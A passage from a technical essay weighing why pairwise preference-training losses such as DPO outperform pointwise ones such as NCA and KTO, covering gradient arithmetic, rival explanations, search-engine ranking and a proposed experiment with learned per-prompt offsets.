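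The maths results are harder to explain by difficulty alone. The 14B SFT model solved 17.2% of AMC23 and 13.5% of Minerva, another of the six problem sets. After preference training, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on AMC23, but on Minerva, ASFT scored 22.7%, compared with 22.3% for ORPO and 18.2% for SimPO.

### From scores to shared weights

Gorbatovski and colleagues support the hypothesis with their theorem that a pairwise loss gives no direct incentive to raise or lower a prompt's two scores together. But the theorem is about changes to the scores, while training changes the weights, and the same weights produce both scores.

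The formulas for a single DPO step show what this means. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the average of the chosen and rejected scores changes in proportion to

$$\frac{\|g_w\|^2 - \|g_l\|^2}{2}$$

Suppose the gradients of the chosen and rejected scores have squared lengths 1 and 3 and an inner product of 0.5. In units of the step size, the chosen score rises by 0.5 and the rejected one falls by 2.5. The gap grows by 3, but the average falls by 1. A pairwise loss can therefore change the prompt bias considerably as a side effect, especially when the rejected response is longer and has a larger gradient. Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge such side effects, but their theorem doesn't establish how large they are, or that a pointwise loss uses more capacity in a real model.

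An 8B model that sees 61,135 pairs once gets only about 480 weight updates, so the limit could also be the number of updates rather than the model's capacity. In that case, longer training might let a model trained with a pointwise loss catch up with one trained with a pairwise loss, without more parameters.

### Rival explanations

The learning rate is one possible cause. On the 8B model, DPO and IPO did best at 10⁻⁶, the highest rate tried, while NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero did best at 3 × 10⁻⁷, the lowest. Even lower rates might have helped these three. But on Mistral, Cal-DPO, APO-Zero and all four pairwise methods did best at 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the pairwise methods were still ahead. So differences in learning rate can't explain the whole gap.

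The best values of β raise a more serious difficulty. Suppose training has lowered the log ratio of a chosen response to −50 and that of the rejected one to −150. At its best β on the 8B model, 0.0003, NCA pushes the chosen score up with a strength of 0.256 and the rejected one down with 0.244 (leaving out the common factor β), a difference of about 4%. The difference is also about 4% for APO-Zero at its best β, 0.003. If log ratios of this size are typical, these losses put little pressure on the prompt bias. Yet both methods did clearly worse than every pairwise method on AlpacaEval 2.

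Another possible explanation is the point at which the sigmoid saturates. At its best β on the 8B model, DPO gives somewhat less weight to pairs with a wide gap, so training gradually concentrates on pairs that the model hasn't separated. NCA at its best β weights all pairs almost equally. A larger β would make NCA's push fade sooner, but the fading would depend on each score's distance from zero, and an easy pair can have two high scores. For pointwise methods, a large β may therefore push scores towards the wrong levels, while a small one loses the focus on difficult pairs. The fixed zero point would still be the root cause under this explanation, but capacity would play no part.

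ORPO's maths results count against this explanation. At its best β on Qwen 14B, 0.005, ORPO weights all pairs about equally, yet it practically tied with DPO for the highest average.

At such a small β, ORPO and ASFT also have nearly the same gradient, so with the same learning rate they should produce nearly the same model. The team tried β values as low as 0.01 for ASFT on maths, but its best average was 2 points below ORPO's. Part of that difference probably comes from the learning rate, how the team selected settings, or chance variation between training runs. Comparing ORPO and ASFT at their smallest shared β would help to measure how much.

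How a loss treats rejected responses could matter independently of prompt bias. A pointwise loss can push harder on one response than on the other, and Gorbatovski and colleagues interpret this imbalance as pressure on the prompt bias. Replacing one loss with the other changes both this pressure and the push on rejected responses, so their experiments can't separate the effect of using capacity on prompt bias from the effect of pushing rejected responses too hard or too weakly.

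Some evidence suggests that the balance between the pushes on chosen and rejected responses affects quality. Wang and colleagues split DPO's gradient into a part for each and built training methods that vary the relative strength of these parts over time. They report that these methods beat the corresponding baselines on preference alignment, reasoning and tool use. If this holds more widely, the equal pushes of a pairwise loss are not always the best choice.

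### Evidence from search engines

The choice between pairwise and pointwise losses predates language models. A search engine scores many documents for each query, and only their order within that query matters. In 2005, Burges and colleagues trained a neural network for this task with a logistic loss on the difference between two scores, the same form DPO uses. Gorbatovski and colleagues cite this and later work as evidence that pairwise losses often rank more reliably than pointwise ones. They add that researchers are still investigating why, and whether the finding applies to language models.

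The analogy supports the idea that differences between queries or prompts can interfere with ranking. But a search engine only sorts existing documents, whereas a language model has to write the answer, so learning to rank answers better doesn't guarantee that the model will write better ones.

### When a pointwise loss is preferable

Pointwise losses are most clearly useful when feedback is unpaired. Suppose a chat service shows each user one answer and collects 9,000 thumbs up and 1,000 thumbs down, all on different prompts. The service has no preference pairs, but KTO and BCO can use all 10,000 judgments. KTO also weights good and bad examples separately, so a developer can correct the imbalance by giving each bad example nine times the weight of a good one.

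Pointwise losses also suit feedback that includes absolute judgments. If both answers to a prompt are wrong, a pairwise loss still makes the less bad one more probable relative to the other. A pointwise loss can make both less probable if each answer has its own label. Chen and colleagues designed NCA to use explicit rewards, such as grades on a scale, which keep information that is lost when feedback only records which of two answers is better.

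A developer may also want to use the trained model's scores to decide whether an answer is good enough to show. Pairwise training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. If two answers to one prompt score 3 and 2, and two answers to another score −1 and −2, the first two aren't necessarily better. A pointwise loss gives the scores a common zero point, but an answer that scores zero isn't necessarily acceptable. The developer still has to check the zero point against absolute ratings.

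The case against pointwise training is weaker when the current policy generates fresh answers. It can generate several answers to each prompt, so training can estimate a baseline for that prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, gives each answer its own reward and subtracts the group's average reward. If one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the differences are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. These sum to zero, as the derivatives of a pairwise loss do, although GRPO never compares two answers directly.

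Rejected answers may also have a different effect in DPO than in PPO and GRPO. In PPO and GRPO, Wang and colleagues found that lowering the probability of bad answers worked against the model's movement towards its final answers throughout training, which they think helps it keep exploring alternatives. In DPO, by contrast, lowering the probability of rejected answers later helped on prompts from a different dataset.

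These differences are a reason not to apply offline results to online training. Gorbatovski and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Calandriello and colleagues that compared contrastive and non-contrastive losses online, and leave an online version of their own comparison to future work.

### An experiment to decide the question

A pointwise loss with a learned offset for each prompt would test the hypothesis more directly. Let $c_\phi(x)$ be the output of a small extra network that predicts the offset from the prompt alone. The loss on a pair is then

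$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta r_w - c_\phi(x)\big) - \log\sigma\big(c_\phi(x) - \beta r_l\big)$$

The offset has to be computed from the prompt or shared across several pairs with the same prompt, because a separate free offset for every pair would turn the loss into a pairwise one. The extra network could take the policy's internal representation of the prompt as input, but its gradient should not change the policy's weights, because learning the offset would then use some of the policy's capacity.

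The experiment would compare five losses with the same score and SFT checkpoint, tune β and the learning rate equally for each, and repeat the best settings with several seeds. An 8B model trained on UltraFeedback would be a good starting point, because the known gap of about five points is large enough to detect.

| Loss | Result if the hypothesis is right |
|---|---|
| Pointwise, fixed zero point | clearly below pairwise |
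| Pointwise, one learned offset for all prompts | slightly better at most |
| Pointwise, learned offset for each prompt | close to pairwise |
| Pairwise | highest |
| Pairwise, plus a penalty on the pair's average score | below plain pairwise |

If the offset for each prompt didn't help even though the extra network predicted the pair averages well, prompt bias would be an unlikely cause of the gap. If the offset did help, the fixed zero point would be a cause of the gap, but this could still be due to saturation or unequal pushes rather than capacity.

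One could test capacity by repeating the comparison while training only add-on matrices (LoRA) of different sizes, and separately with more passes through the data. One would need to rate each task's difficulty from the SFT model's scores before looking at the gaps between pairwise and pointwise losses. If capacity is the limit, larger add-ons should eventually close the gap. If only more passes close it, the pointwise models needed more training.
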